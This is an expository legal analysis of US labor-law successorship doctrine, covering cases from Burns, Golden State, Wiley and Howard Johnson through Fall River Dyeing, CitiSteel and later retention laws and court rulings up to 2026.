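The Court let the Board balance the interests of the buyer, the public and the worker, and found the result reasonable. Baker could get his job back only from whoever ran the plant. The employees who stayed would "understandably view their job situations as essentially unaltered", so they might think a refusal to reinstate him continued Golden State's policy. They might strike over it or conclude that supporting a union was dangerous. Firing the most active union supporters can also leave the others without leaders.

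The Court thought the burden on the buyer was small. Jackson had disagreed, arguing that somebody else might lose a job to make room for Baker, and that the Board would suspect any attempt to dismiss Baker if he then worked badly. He also predicted that buyers would avoid the risk by hiring none of the old workforce, which *Burns* allows as long as their reason is not the union. That would be a serious drawback, but few buyers of a running business would give up its experienced staff to avoid one worker's back pay.

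The justices also questioned Come about an odd consequence of his position. If Golden State had reinstated Baker the day before the sale, All American could have declined to hire him, as it could any other employee. The Supreme Court accepted this in a footnote. Baker therefore had no general right to a job with the buyer, and All American had to hire him only because nobody had yet remedied his dismissal.

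### Who pays in the end

Golden State argued that it should owe back pay only up to the date of the sale. The Court instead upheld an order making the two companies liable "jointly or severally", so Baker could collect the whole sum from either, but only once. A seller should not escape liability for its own violation by selling the business, and the worker should not lose his money because the buyer becomes insolvent. The order left Golden State owing more for every month that All American delayed hiring Baker. The Court answered that a seller can guard against such delay in the contract of sale.

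A buyer can protect itself by paying less or by asking for an indemnity, a promise that the seller will reimburse it. Suppose a plant would be worth $1 million with no claims against it, and a fired worker has an even chance of winning $60,000. The buyer could offer $970,000 and bear the risk, or pay the full price and take an indemnity. The reduction might be too small, but DuRoss thought the lower price was usually safer because an indemnity is worth nothing if the seller has no money left when the claim falls due.

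He also reported that by 1989 the Board was making knowledge easier to prove. It had inferred knowledge in one case from a buyer's questions about the seller's liabilities, and in another from an indemnity clause that referred only generally to the Act. It now required buyers to prove that they had not known. The inference makes sense when a buyer's questions uncovered a real claim. A standard clause in a sale contract does not show that the buyer knew of one, because a careful lawyer would include the clause anyway.

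### Why a debt can pass when a contract does not

The U.S. Supreme Court saw no conflict with *Burns*, because Congress had a policy against imposing contract terms but none against making a buyer remedy a violation. The results differ because the duty to reinstate Baker, unlike a contract term, had never depended on anyone's consent. Knowledge cannot explain the difference, since Burns had known about the union contract.

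An inherited union contract restricts how a buyer runs the business, whereas Baker's claim was for one job and a sum of money, which a buyer can offset by negotiating a lower price. That solution assumes that the buyer can bargain with someone who benefits from the sale, and that the violator can afford to pay.

### When the seller has no money

In August 2006 Leiferman, a company that sold and installed car windows around Minneapolis, changed its workers' terms of employment before its talks with their union had reached a genuine deadlock. It had also defaulted on its loans and could not pay what it owed. In September a Minnesota court appointed a receiver to run the business and find a buyer. The receiver told nine potential bidders about the union's charges. The winning bidder, WRS, took over in early 2007 after Leiferman's main lender agreed to indemnify WRS. The Board later held WRS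 liable for $54,518.25.

WRS argued that this was unfair to the lender, which was still owed more than $3 million. A lender with security over a company's assets normally ranks ahead of workers with unsecured claims, but here the lender would pay the workers. The Eighth Circuit answered in *National Labor Relations Board v. Leiferman Enterprises, LLC* (2011) that the lender had freely agreed to the indemnity to get the business sold. The Minnesota court had approved the sale "free and clear of any liens and encumbrances", but the Eighth Circuit held that this did not help WRS, because the indemnity was one of the approved terms.

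WRS also argued that it had not continued the old business, because it had hired only five of Leiferman's 15 installers. The court looked instead at the new workforce, where those five were a majority of the seven installers. WRS had also hired nine store managers who used to install glass for Leiferman, and had them install it again. The court considered the changes in management, equipment and methods relatively minor.

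The lender's consent is a weaker answer than the court suggested. According to the NLRB's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in 2012 when WRS sought Supreme Court review, every prospective buyer had insisted on the indemnity. They needed it because of the rule in *Golden State*, so the rule in effect moved about $55,000 from the lender to the workers. The workers also didn't need anything that only WRS could provide, since the order was only for money. The better justification is that WRS bought a running business knowing of the claim, and that lenders to unionized companies can allow for this risk when they set interest rates.

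The NLRB maintained that the case did not decide whether back pay ranks ahead of secured loans in a bankruptcy or receivership. It distinguished a 2003 decision by another appeals court, which had let a bankruptcy court sell the airline TWA to American Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims. It also distinguished *Peters v. NLRB* (1998), in which the Sixth Circuit refused to hold a second buyer liable for the original owner's violations. The second buyer never had a chance to negotiate a lower price or an indemnity with that owner.

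Burns never negotiated with Wackenhut either. If Wackenhut had fired a guard at Lockheed for recruiting union members, the guard could have claimed back pay from Wackenhut, but under the reasoning in *Peters* his claim to a job with Burns would have been much weaker. The Board could reply that Burns could have allowed for the cost in its bid to Lockheed if it had known about the guard.

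## Wiley and Howard Johnson: a merger, a restaurant sale and the buyer's choice of staff

Eight years before *Burns*, the U.S. Supreme Court made a company answer for promises in a union contract it had never signed. On 2 October 1961, John Wiley & Sons, a publisher with about 300 employees, none of them in a union, absorbed a smaller publisher, Interscience, by merger. Interscience had about 80 employees, 40 of them under a union agreement that ran until the end of January 1962. Almost all of those 40 stayed with Wiley.

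Wiley argued that the merger had ended the agreement for all purposes. The union claimed that the 40 workers had already earned certain rights under it, including seniority, severance pay and payments into a pension fund, and wanted an arbitrator to rule on them. It did not ask Wiley to negotiate a new agreement. A week before the old agreement expired, the union sued under section 301 to make Wiley arbitrate.

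The Court ruled for the union in *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964). It accepted that ordinary contract law would not bind a company that had never consented. But federal policy treated arbitration as the substitute for strikes, and the Court did not want a change in corporate structure to end the duty to arbitrate automatically. The duty survived only if there was "substantial continuity of identity in the business enterprise", which the Court found in the "wholesale transfer" of Interscience's staff. The arbitrator could award only what the old agreement promised, though that might include benefits that workers had earned before the agreement expired and would collect afterwards.

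A duty to arbitrate can bind an employer to the old contract's terms, because the arbitrator applies the contract. The arbitrator in Wiley's case ruled in 1970, more than eight years after the merger. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *Howard Johnson*, he held that the Interscience agreement stayed in force while Wiley ran the old business as a unit in much the same way. In his view, it ended when Wiley closed the Interscience plant and absorbed the employees into its workforce. So for a time Wiley owed the workers the old terms, an obligation the Court declined to impose on Burns two years later.

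### A buyer that kept nine of 53

The Court declined to settle the conflict between *Wiley* and *Burns* in *Howard Johnson*. The Grissoms, a group of local owners, ran a Howard Johnson's restaurant and motor lodge in Belleville, Michigan, under franchises. They had a union agreement at each, and both agreements were to bind the employer's "successors, assigns, purchasers, lessees or transferees". The Interscience agreement in *Wiley* had no such clause.

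In June 1972 the franchisor, Howard Johnson, agreed to buy the equipment and lease the buildings, and stated in writing that it would not take on the union agreements. On 9 July the Grissoms gave notice to all 53 of their employees. Howard Johnson advertised the jobs in local newspapers and at the restaurant and motor lodge. It began operating with 45 employees, nine of whom had worked for the Grissoms, and hired none of their supervisors.

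The union called this a "lockout" and sued under section 301 to make both companies arbitrate. The Grissoms agreed to arbitrate, but Howard Johnson refused, and two lower courts ordered it to do so because of *Wiley*. They reasoned that *Burns* concerned a Board order, while this was a suit to compel arbitration, as *Wiley* had been. The Supreme Court had suggested that distinction in *Burns*, but it reversed by eight votes to one, holding that a new employer's rights should not depend on where the union brings its claim. It then said it didn't need to decide whether *Wiley* and *Burns* could be reconciled, because the facts of *Wiley* were so different from those in this case.

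Henry (1978), in *Is There Arbitration After Burns?*, blamed the inconsistency on faulty legal analysis in *Burns* and wanted courts to reject *Burns* where it undermined *Wiley*. But the Court had already narrowed *Wiley* in *Howard Johnson*, so a union that relies on *Wiley* has to show facts close to *Wiley*'s.

### What separated the publisher from the restaurant

| | *Wiley* (1964) | *Howard Johnson* (1974) |
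|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Merger | Purchase of equipment and lease of buildings |
| Old employer afterwards | Ceased to exist | Survived, with rent coming in from the buyer |
| Old staff the new employer took on | Almost all of the 40 in the union | 9 of 53 |
| Clause binding successors | None | In both agreements |
| Duty to arbitrate | Yes | No |

The Court said the form of the deal mattered for two reasons. State law generally makes the surviving company in a merger liable for the obligations of the company it absorbs, so Wiley could reasonably have expected to inherit some of them. And because Interscience had disappeared, the union could not have enforced the agreement against anyone if Wiley were not bound by it. The Grissoms, by contrast, were still in business as landlords and could pay if an arbitrator found they had broken their contract.

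The point about the Grissoms is only half convincing. They could pay damages, but they no longer had a restaurant to employ anyone in, and the union mainly wanted jobs. Six months earlier, in *Golden State*, the Court had relied on this same difficulty when it made a buyer reinstate a worker even though the seller still existed. The better distinction is that the worker's claim in *Golden State* came from a statute, while the union in Belleville relied on a contract.

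The Court called the difference in staffing "even more important". The union in *Wiley* was pressing the claims of people who now worked for Wiley, while the union in Belleville was acting mainly for people whom Howard Johnson had never employed. The Belleville union argued that the old agreement allowed dismissals only for just cause and layoffs only by seniority, so Howard Johnson had to hire everyone it could not have dismissed on those grounds. At oral argument the union's lawyer conceded that he would have made the same argument if Howard Johnson had hired none of the old staff. The Court thought this argument incompatible with *Burns*, under which a buyer need not hire any of the seller's employees. It therefore held that, for the purpose of arbitration, a business continues only if the new employer keeps a substantial part of the workforce.

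Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, thought the business had plainly continued. The food, name and address were the same, and Howard Johnson already had substantial control over how its franchisees ran the place. The only change was the staff, which Howard Johnson had replaced. Douglas adopted the appeals court's description of the company's argument as "bootstrap": it did not have to arbitrate its refusal to hire the old employees because it was not a successor, and it was not a successor because it had refused to hire them.

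The argument is circular if the parties are disputing the freedom to hire. The majority avoided this by assuming that *Burns* had already settled that freedom. But the contractor in *Burns* had hired most of the old guards, so the Court did not need to decide in that case what happens when the buyer of a whole business replaces nearly everyone. Douglas was also right that the rule lets a new employer decide for itself whether it will be bound.

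### One buyer, several answers

The appeals court first decided that Howard Johnson was a successor and then asked what successors owe. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in a footnote. Howard Johnson was "of course" a successor in the everyday sense, since it now ran a restaurant that the Grissoms used to run, but that did not settle what it owed. A court has to consider the particular obligation at issue, such as bargaining, arbitrating or remedying an unfair labor practice, and weigh the interests of the new employer and the workers in light of the policy behind that obligation. The Court decided only that Howard Johnson did not have to arbitrate, and left open whether it was a successor for any other purpose.

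Suppose a buyer takes over a restaurant with 53 union employees and reopens it on a smaller scale with 25, including 15 from the old staff. Those 15 are 60 percent of the new workforce, so if the restaurant is otherwise much the same, the buyer must bargain with the union. But it might not have to arbitrate. In *Howard Johnson* the Court approved of lower courts that had asked, in arbitration cases, whether the buyer hired a majority of the *seller's* employees, and here the buyer hired only 28 percent of them. If the buyer also knew that the seller had unlawfully fired a cook for organizing, it might have to give the cook a job and back pay under *Golden State*. Unless it had agreed to the old contract, it could pay everyone less than the seller did.

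If the Grissoms had unlawfully fired a cook, the case for making Howard Johnson rehire him would have been weaker than in *Golden State*. The Court there worried about how a refusal would look to employees who had stayed through the sale, and only nine had stayed in Belleville. Judging each duty by its purpose makes it hard for a buyer to know in advance everything it will owe, but it keeps the buyer from taking on duties whose purpose has nothing to do with its case.

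### How far a buyer can choose its way out

Howard Johnson had 33 restaurant jobs and 12 motor lodge jobs to fill. It could have hired 16 of the Grissoms' employees for the restaurant and six for the motor lodge without their forming a majority in either place. If it had hired one more for each, it would probably have had to bargain with the union at both. A buyer that plans its hiring therefore has a good deal of control over whether it must bargain with the seller's union.

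What discourages most buyers is the cost. Howard Johnson had to find 36 newcomers within about two weeks of the Grissoms' notice, and it trained recruits at another of its sites in Ann Arbor before the changeover. That is feasible for a restaurant chain. It would be much harder for the buyer of a chemical plant, who needs people who already know the equipment. So the workers most likely to bring their union with them are those whom a buyer can't easily replace, and they already have more bargaining power than most. Cleaners, guards and kitchen staff are easier to replace and so more exposed. (EU law has a similar weakness in trades that depend mainly on workers.)

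Even so, a new owner may not refuse to hire the old employees because they belong to a union, or to avoid having to recognize one. Stopping at 22 hires could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on the buyer's motive. Nobody suggested that Howard Johnson had an unlawful one.

Motive is hard to prove when an employer is careful about what it says, but the valet parking company that refused to hire a hospital's unionized attendants stated its motive openly. According to the NLRB's *Parking Systems Plus, Inc* (2026), an executive told one attendant, Francis Gil Reyes, that the company would not hire her colleagues "because you guys have a union". As in *Love's Barbeque*, the Board presumed that the company would otherwise have hired all or substantially all of the old staff. It therefore treated the company as a successor, as if most of its workforce had come from the previous contractor.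 The Board ordered the company to offer the attendants jobs, pay them what they had lost, bargain with the union, and restore the previous contractor's terms until the talks ended in agreement or deadlock.

This remedy is strong but slow. The union filed its charge in December 2023, and the Board ruled in June 2026. The Board can ask a federal court for a temporary order while a case is pending, and it did so here. A district court refused in November 2024, and an appeals court reversed that refusal in 2025. Many parking attendants would have needed other work long before then. An employer that expects such a delay may still think the risk worth taking, especially if it has not disclosed its reasons.

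### Disguised continuations and promises by the seller

Only a genuinely new employer is free to choose its staff. If the Grissoms had merely moved the restaurant into another company of their own, that company would have been a disguised continuance of the old employer or, in legal terms, its "alter ego", and the union agreements would still have bound it. It could not have freely dismissed the staff and advertised their jobs, because the agreements restricted dismissals.

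The Court found that the franchise did not bring Howard Johnson under this rule. The company had strict standards for how its franchisees built and ran their premises, but it had owned no share in the Belleville business. The franchise agreements did not restrict how the Grissoms hired staff or dealt with the union, and there was no evidence that Howard Johnson had helped to negotiate the union agreements.

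The Board can sometimes hold two related companies liable without deciding whether one is the other's "alter ego", or disguise. Chemical Solvents, a Cleveland firm, had handed its trucking to Turn-To Transport. According to the Board's case summary (NLRB, 2015), it held both companies liable as a "single employer" and left the alter ego question undecided because the answer would not have changed the remedy.

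A union can also try to protect itself in advance by negotiating a successorship clause. The clauses in Belleville provided that a buyer would be bound, but they failed against Howard Johnson because two parties can't impose a contract on a third that has refused it. A clause can instead require the seller to find a buyer who will assume the agreement. A buyer who assumes it has consented to be bound. If the seller chooses a buyer who won't, it has broken its own promise and owes damages.

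In another footnote, the Court mentioned that the union might have asked a judge to block the sale. That remedy is uncertain, since the Court cited a shipping case in which a trial judge granted such an order and an appeals court set it aside. The union also has to learn of the sale in time. In Belleville the parties signed on 16 June, the staff received notice on 9 July, and the buyer took over at midnight on 23 July. Once a sale is complete, the union has only a claim for money against the seller, which is worth something only if the seller kept enough of the price to pay it. Still, a seller facing a large claim has a reason to look for a buyer willing to take on the contract, even at a lower price.

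### Laws that require a new employer to keep the staff

Some cities and states require new employers to keep existing staff for a time. New York City's *Displaced Building Service Workers Protection Act* requires new building owners, managers, contractors and commercial tenants to keep the existing cleaners, porters and similar staff for 90 days. During that period, the new employer may dismiss them only for cause or if the building needs fewer people. Afterward, it must offer continued work to those whose performance it considers satisfactory. According to JD Supra, New Jersey's law requires 60 days.

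These laws protect jobs and do not mention bargaining, but they make the rule in *Burns* harder to apply. On the first day after a takeover, nearly the whole workforce comes from the old employer, so the union has its majority even though the new employer did not choose any of those workers. If the duty to bargain comes from the new employer's own hiring decisions, it may not have begun yet.

GVS Properties bought buildings in New York City and took over maintenance work that a unionized contractor had been doing, according to Mondaq's *NLRB Forces Buyers to Become Successors Against Their Will* (2015). It kept the workers, as the city required, but refused to bargain with their union. In *Paulsen v. GVS* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2012), a regional director of the Board asked for a temporary order against the company. The judge sided with the company. Proskauer's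 *Displaced Building Service Workers Protection Act Development* (2012) reports his holding that nobody could tell whether a new employer was a successor until the required 90 days were over.

In August 2015 the Board reached the opposite result by two votes to one. It held that successorship is determined when the new employer takes control and hires the old staff, even if a law required it to hire them. According to Jones Day's *Successor Employer Determination Must Be Made When Buyer Takes Control of Business* (2015), the Board reasoned that GVS had made a "conscious decision" to buy the buildings, knowing what the law required. The Board had also treated employers as successors in earlier cases when the old workers were only on probation. Member Johnson dissented because GVS had not hired anyone voluntarily, and he would have counted the workforce after the 90 days.

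The difference could decide whether the workers have a union. Suppose a new owner inherits ten porters and, when the 90 days end, replaces six it finds unsatisfactory. Under the majority's rule, the owner has had to bargain with the union since the first day. Under Johnson's, only four of the ten porters now come from the old staff, so the owner has no duty to bargain unless the union can prove that the owner dismissed the six because of their union membership. Johnson's rule would also have left the porters without a recognized union during the 90 days in which the owner was judging their work.

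The comparison with probation is weaker than the Board suggested, since an employer that takes people on probation has chosen them. The Board's other argument is better. *Burns* protects a union's majority among the people who do the work, and the porters' support for their union doesn't depend on why the new owner kept them. But the ruling changes what *Burns* offers a buyer, because where a retention law applies, the buyer can avoid the union only by not buying the building. The law firm Ogletree Deakins thought this cast doubt on whether retention laws were constitutional. It also noted that the ruling made a concession to employers, in that a retention law does not automatically make the new owner a "perfectly clear" successor. The owner may therefore have to keep the porters and bargain with their union, but still be able to pay them less from the start.

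GVS asked a court to review the decision, but the court never settled the question. The Board vacated its own order in April 2017 because the dispute was moot and no longer needed a ruling (NLRB, 2017). A later Board is therefore freer to adopt Johnson's view.

### Retention laws in 2025 and 2026

Since 2009 the federal government has twice adopted a retention rule for its own service contractors and twice dropped it. According to the Federal Register's *Nondisplacement of Qualified Workers Under Service Contracts* (2020), an executive order of January 2009 gave workers who would otherwise lose their jobs a right of first refusal with the next contractor. President Trump revoked it in October 2019. President Biden issued a similar order in November 2021, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The Department of Labor's *Nondisplacement of Qualified Workers Under Service Contracts* (2025)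 removed the accompanying regulations on 22 December 2025.

Biden's rule had probably never protected anyone. It applied only to contracts that agencies advertised after a separate council had added it to federal purchasing regulations, which the council never did. The Department knew of no contract offer that included the rule, although it estimated that nearly 120,000 firms held service contracts of the general type the rule concerned. A guard or cleaner on a federal contract now has no federal right to keep the job when the contractor changes.

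Connecticut moved in the other direction in May 2026, when the governor signed a new labor law (WSHU, *Lamont signs expansive new CT labor law*, 2026). Its retention rules take effect on 1 July 2027. According to Pullman & Comley's *The 2026 Session of the Connecticut General Assembly* (2026), they cover people in cleaning, maintenance and security who work at least 16 hours a week and have been at the site for 60 days. The sites include large apartment and office buildings, schools, shopping malls and warehouses, but the law exempts contracts awarded by the state or federal government. The new employer must keep the staff for 90 days and may dismiss them in that time only for just cause. If it needs fewer people, it must choose by seniority and put the others on a preferential hiring list.

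An employer that ignores these rules faces a penalty of $500 to $1,000 per worker per day. A contractor that turned away all 40 guards at a warehouse would face $20,000 to $40,000 a day, before back pay, so few contractors would save money by bringing in their own staff.

The law, as Pullman & Comley describe it, does not require the new contractor to keep the guards' old pay rate. The contractor must give each guard a written offer that states the rate of pay, the hours and the benefits. If that offer is the first thing the guards hear from the contractor, it probably also counts as the early announcement that lets a successor set its own terms under *Burns*. A guard who earned $24 an hour could keep her job and her union but start at $21.

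## Fall River Dyeing: how US law decides that a business has continued

The Lockheed guards changed employers overnight, and the Sacramento bottling plant kept running through its sale, so both businesses had clearly continued. Continuity was much harder to see in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), where a textile plant had closed for months before a new company reopened part of it with fewer workers.

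Sterlingwale had dyed and finished cloth in Fall River, Massachusetts, for more than 30 years. Most of its business was "converting", which meant buying unfinished fabric, dyeing it and selling it to clothing makers. The rest was "commission" dyeing, which meant dyeing customers' own fabric for a fee. According to the *Brief for the National Labor Relations Board* filed in the case, the production workforce fell from more than 200 in 1979 to about 150 in 1982. The workers' union agreed in 1980 to extend its contract for a year without a raise, but in February 1982 Sterlingwale ran out of capital for converting and laid off all its production workers. A skeleton crew shipped the last orders and maintained the machines while the president, Leonard Ansin, looked for a partner. He did not find one, and in late summer the company turned its assets over to its creditors.

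Herbert Chace and Arthur Friedman then formed a new company, Fall River Dyeing & Finishing. Chace had worked at Sterlingwale for 27 years, run its sales, and taken part in negotiations with the union. Friedman was president of Marcamy, a major Sterlingwale customer. Marcamy acquired the plant and machines from the creditors and transferred them to the new company, which planned to do only commission dyeing. It began hiring in September 1982, seven months after the layoff.

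On 19 October the union asked the company to bargain. The company replied that the request had "no legal basis". The Board ordered it to bargain, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by six votes to three. Justice Powell wrote the dissent, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice O'Connor. Powell, Rehnquist and Justice Brennan had all opposed the duty to bargain in *Burns*, but Brennan now joined the majority.

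### A union certified long ago

For the first year after a union is certified, the Board presumes almost conclusively that a majority of workers support it. After that, the Board still presumes majority support, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. The guards' union in *Burns* was still in its first year, while the textile union had represented the Sterlingwale workers for almost 30 years. The Court held that the rebuttable presumption also survives a change of employer.

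The Court reasoned that a union is especially vulnerable during a change of employer, because it has no relationship with the new employer and doesn't know its plans. Workers who have just been through a layoff mainly want to keep their new jobs, and may avoid the union if they think supporting it is risky. They may also blame it for the layoff. Some of the workers at Fall River were unhappy that the union had failed to get health insurance, severance and vacation pay from Sterlingwale, their previous employer. Without the presumption of majority support, an employer could use the change to get rid of a union when its support was weakest.

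Powell suggested that the presumption should weaken as the certification gets older. But his argument, like Rehnquist's doubts about the union's majority in *Burns*, applies equally to a plant that has never changed hands. Justice White, who had written *Burns*, did not join this part of the Court's opinion, although he agreed with the rest.

### The factors at the dyeing plant

The Court took its general test from *Golden State*. A new employer continues the old business if it has acquired substantial assets and carried on operations "without interruption or substantial change". The Board calls this "substantial continuity" and looks at seven things, none of them decisive alone. (The EU test uses a list that overlaps with this one.)

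| Factor | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business | Dyeing and finishing cloth | No more converting, which had been 60 to 70 percent of the business in 1981 |
| Jobs | Same job classifications | Fewer workers |
| Working conditions | Same machines, in one of the old buildings | Fewer but longer shifts, and a smaller plant |
| Supervisors | 8 of 12 had been supervisors at Sterlingwale, and 3 had been production workers there | One came from elsewhere |
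| Production process | Same process | Nothing significant |
| Products | No new product line | The company no longer sold cloth of its own |
| Customers | Old customers provided more than half of the business | The company had to win them back without Sterlingwale's customer lists |

The end of converting was less of a break than it seems, even if it was the most visible change. Sterlingwale had done almost nothing but commission dyeing in its early years, and the NLRB pointed out in its brief that the company had been moving back toward it since 1979. The figure on customers is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears, because much of this business came from Marcamy, the new company's own parent. That also weakens Powell's view that the new company had won the old customers through its marketing skill.

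Powell also stressed that the company had not taken on Sterlingwale's name or debts and had outbid other buyers for leftover inventory at a public auction. The Court gave these facts little weight because Chace and Friedman had formed the company to acquire Sterlingwale's assets and use its trained workforce, and because how a successor obtains the assets generally doesn't matter if the other factors show continuity.

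### Why the Board takes the workers' standpoint

The Court gave little weight to the end of the converting business because the Board judges continuity from the standpoint of the workers the new employer has kept, and considers whether they would see their jobs as "essentially unaltered". The owners no longer needed capital to buy cloth or a sales force to sell it, but someone operating a dyeing machine did the same work no matter who owned the cloth.

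The Court justified this by the Act's aim of preventing industrial conflict. Workers who keep their jobs but lose their union are likely to be angry, and may strike. The NLRB's brief offered what is probably a better reason. The duty to bargain rests on a presumption that the workers still support their union, and a change that hardly affects their work gives them little reason to withdraw that support.

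But the Board infers the workers' standpoint from conditions at the plant rather than asking them whether they still want the union. Three days before the Board's hearing in May 1983, some employees signed petitions against the union. One employee testified that people signed because they feared the case would delay a raise. The administrative law judge held that the petitions had no bearing on the company's obligations in January. An appeals court added that an employer cannot rely on a loss of support foreseeably caused by its own unlawful refusal to bargain.

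### Seven months without production

The company argued that the seven-month gap and its use of newspaper advertisements to hire workers showed that the old business had ended. The Court answered that a gap matters only if other facts also point to a break. If the rest of the business has continued, a few months without production may be a normal start-up period. The workers might also have thought the gap was shorter, since the skeleton crew was still shipping goods after the layoff and the union knew that Ansin was looking for a buyer. The company had also meant the advertisements to reach Sterlingwale's old workforce.

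Powell counted nine months between the end of Sterlingwale's production and the start of the new company's in November. Sterlingwale had laid the workers off indefinitely and stopped paying their insurance premiums, and their contract had expired in April. He thought the workers could not reasonably have expected a company that did not yet exist to give them their jobs back. He cited *Radiant Fashions* (1973), in which the Board found no successorship after a gap of at most three months, even though the new company used the same premises, equipment and supervisors. But that company also served a different market and had not acquired the old company's customers in the sale.

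Powell was probably right about what the workers expected in the summer of 1982, but the majority's test concerns how the jobs looked to the workers who came back. A machine operator who returned to the same machine in the autumn could recognize her old job, even if she had hardly expected to get it back. The majority confused the issue by also arguing that the workers had some hope in the meantime, which its test did not require.

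### Which date to count on

The company had to bargain only if former Sterlingwale workers made up a majority of its workforce, and whether they did depended on when the Board counted them.

| Date | Workers at the new company | From Sterlingwale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1982 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Mid-January 1983 | 55 | 36 | 65% |
| Mid-April 1983 | 107 | 52 or 53 | 49% or 50%, just short of a majority |

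The Board measures what share of the new workforce came from the old one. If it had measured what share of the old workforce the company rehired, the union would have lost on every date, because 36 of about 150 workers is only 24 percent, and 53 is 35 percent. The Court noted that *Burns* had left some confusion about which share counts, and that the Board and the appeals courts had settled on the share of the new workforce.

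To choose the date, the Board used a rule it had developed for union elections at growing workplaces. Holding an election early lets a few workers decide for many, but waiting can leave workers without a union for months or years. The Board therefore waits until the employer has a "substantial and representative complement" of workers. It considers whether the employer has filled most types of job and reached normal production, as well as how much the workforce is likely to grow, how soon, and how certain that growth is.

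October was too early under this rule. The company had only 21 workers, and its first recruits spent four to six weeks getting the plant ready and then a month on trial production. By mid-January it had reached its initial goal of one full shift and was producing normally. It had filled nearly every type of job, and its 55 workers were just over half of the 107 it would have in April. The Board therefore chose mid-January, when workers from the old company had a clear majority.

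The company, quoting *Burns*, wanted the Board to wait for the "full complement" of workers. The Court replied that *Burns* had used the phrase when discussing when a successor may set its own initial terms. It also thought a full complement could be hard to identify, given the "expansionist dreams of many new entrepreneurs". Waiting would also neglect the workers' interest in having a union as soon as possible, which the Court thought was especially strong for those who had returned to much the same jobs.

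Powell accepted that the Board need not wait if future growth is speculative, but he thought this growth was nearly certain. He and the majority relied on the same testimony from the company's vice president, who said that the company planned to fill one shift and then "see how business would be", and that it planned to have two full shifts by the end of March or April. The majority concluded that the second shift depended on business, while Powell concluded that the company expected it. Powell added that the second shift had already begun limited work in January, and that textile finishing normally needs two shifts.

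Powell also denied that the January workforce was representative. The company hired 52 more people by mid-April, and only 16 or 17 of them came from Sterlingwale. By the hearing in May, the Board could see that the former Sterlingwale workers were no longer a majority. Powell thought it unfair to hold the company to an estimate that had already proved wrong, and to give the new workers a union they had never chosen.

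Powell made the stronger argument about the second shift, since three months is not long to wait for growth that an employer has planned and already started. But if Sterlingwale had stayed open and doubled its staff, the union would not have lost its position just because the new workers had never voted for it. As the NLRB's brief argued, the same growth under a successor should be treated the same way. The company could also have asked the Board for an election if it doubted the union's support, but it never did.

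The rule nevertheless tends to favor unions. A company reopening a plant needs people who know the machines, so it is likely to hire many of the old workers first, and their share of the workforce will be largest if the count is taken early. The Court considered this fair because a company that hires trained workers benefits from their training.

The employer also has to work out the date on its own. If it recognizes the union too soon, it may be unlawfully supporting a union without a majority, and if it waits too long, it is unlawfully refusing to bargain. The Court considered this risk acceptable because the employer knows its own hiring plans and because an honest mistake should lead only to an order to correct it.

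### A request that came too early

A successor has to bargain only after the union asks it to. The union at Fall River asked by letter in October, but the duty to bargain didn't arise until January. One Board member would have dismissed the case because the union never repeated its request. But under the Board's "continuing demand" rule, a request made too early stays in force until the employer has a representative workforce, so the October letter was enough.

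The Court approved the rule because a union usually cannot know when the right date will come. This union had asked Ansin to keep it informed, but it learned of the takeover only afterward. The employer knows whom it has hired and can easily check whether it has already received a request. The Court thought the rule would make less sense where a union is trying to organize a workplace for the first time, because the union then knows better than the employer how many workers support it.

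### A steel mill that changed too much

In *CitiSteel USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1995), the D.C. Circuit decided that a rebuilt steel mill in Claymont, Delaware, was no longer the same business. Phoenix Steel had stopped making steel there in January 1987. CITIC, a Chinese state investor, bought the mill for $13 million in 1988 through a new company, CitiSteel, which spent $25 million modernizing it. Production resumed in February 1989. By April the mill had 124 production and maintenance workers, most of them from Phoenix, so the union had its majority. The Board ordered CitiSteel to bargain, but the court refused to enforce the order because it found no substantial continuity between the two businesses.

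Phoenix had made many kinds of specialty steel in small quantities, while CitiSteel mass-produced a few kinds. CitiSteel planned to use 300 to 350 workers to produce as much steel as 600 to 1,000 had produced before. It also cut 134 job classifications to about 25, trained workers in one another's tasks, and let them work with much less supervision. One man now operated the computer that controlled a casting machine, a job a foreman had done at Phoenix. Another quit partly because he had to do a greater number and variety of tasks.

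Because so much else had changed, the court also gave weight to the two years without production. The local union's president had taken a job in another state, and the union had closed its hall. The sale had raised national security concerns, and the mill could not reopen until Delaware changed a law on coastal development. The court concluded that the workers had no real expectation of getting their jobs back.

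The Board had argued that each worker still mainly did the work he had done for Phoenix, and that some extra duties would not change his attitude toward his job. The court answered that the workers themselves had described their jobs as different. Their descriptions are good evidence under a test based on the workers' standpoint, but they don't show that the workers had stopped wanting a union. A worker with wider duties might want a union even more, to negotiate higher pay for the extra work.

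The two cases differ partly in degree. CitiSteel changed the workers' daily tasks, whereas the dyeing company changed how the business earned money. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit had found continuity where renovations cost only 10 percent of the purchase price and did not change the plant's essential operations.

### Deference to the Board after *Loper Bright*

The U.S. Supreme Court deferred to the Board in *Fall River*. It was prepared to uphold any Board rule that was "rational and consistent with the Act" and any finding of fact supported by substantial evidence. Courts could still reject the Board's findings, as in *CitiSteel*. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended general deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges must determine the limits of that discretion.

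In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the Board's "successor bar", which shielded unions from challenge for up to a year after a takeover (*Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, 2026). The Board had refused to consider the new owner's evidence that most workers in each of the hospital's five bargaining units, and all of them in one, rejected the union. The court held by two votes to one that the Act guarantees workers a free choice and majority rule, and that the Board has no authority to suspend either.

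Judge Randolph argued in dissent that *Fall River* required the court to defer to the Board. *Loper Bright* had overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that treated gaps in a statute as permission for the agency to fill them, but *Fall River*, decided three years after *Chevron*, never cited it. Randolph argued that the Supreme Court had deferred because Congress made the Board primarily responsible for labor policy, and that *Loper Bright* did not change that. The majority replied that *Fall River* protects only rules consistent with the Act, and that judges must decide for themselves whether a rule is consistent.

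Randolph was probably right about where the deference in *Fall River* came from, but deference cannot justify a rule that the Act forbids. The rules in *Fall River* look fairly safe because the Supreme Court has approved them and they let an employer prove that the union has lost its majority, which the successor bar did not allow.

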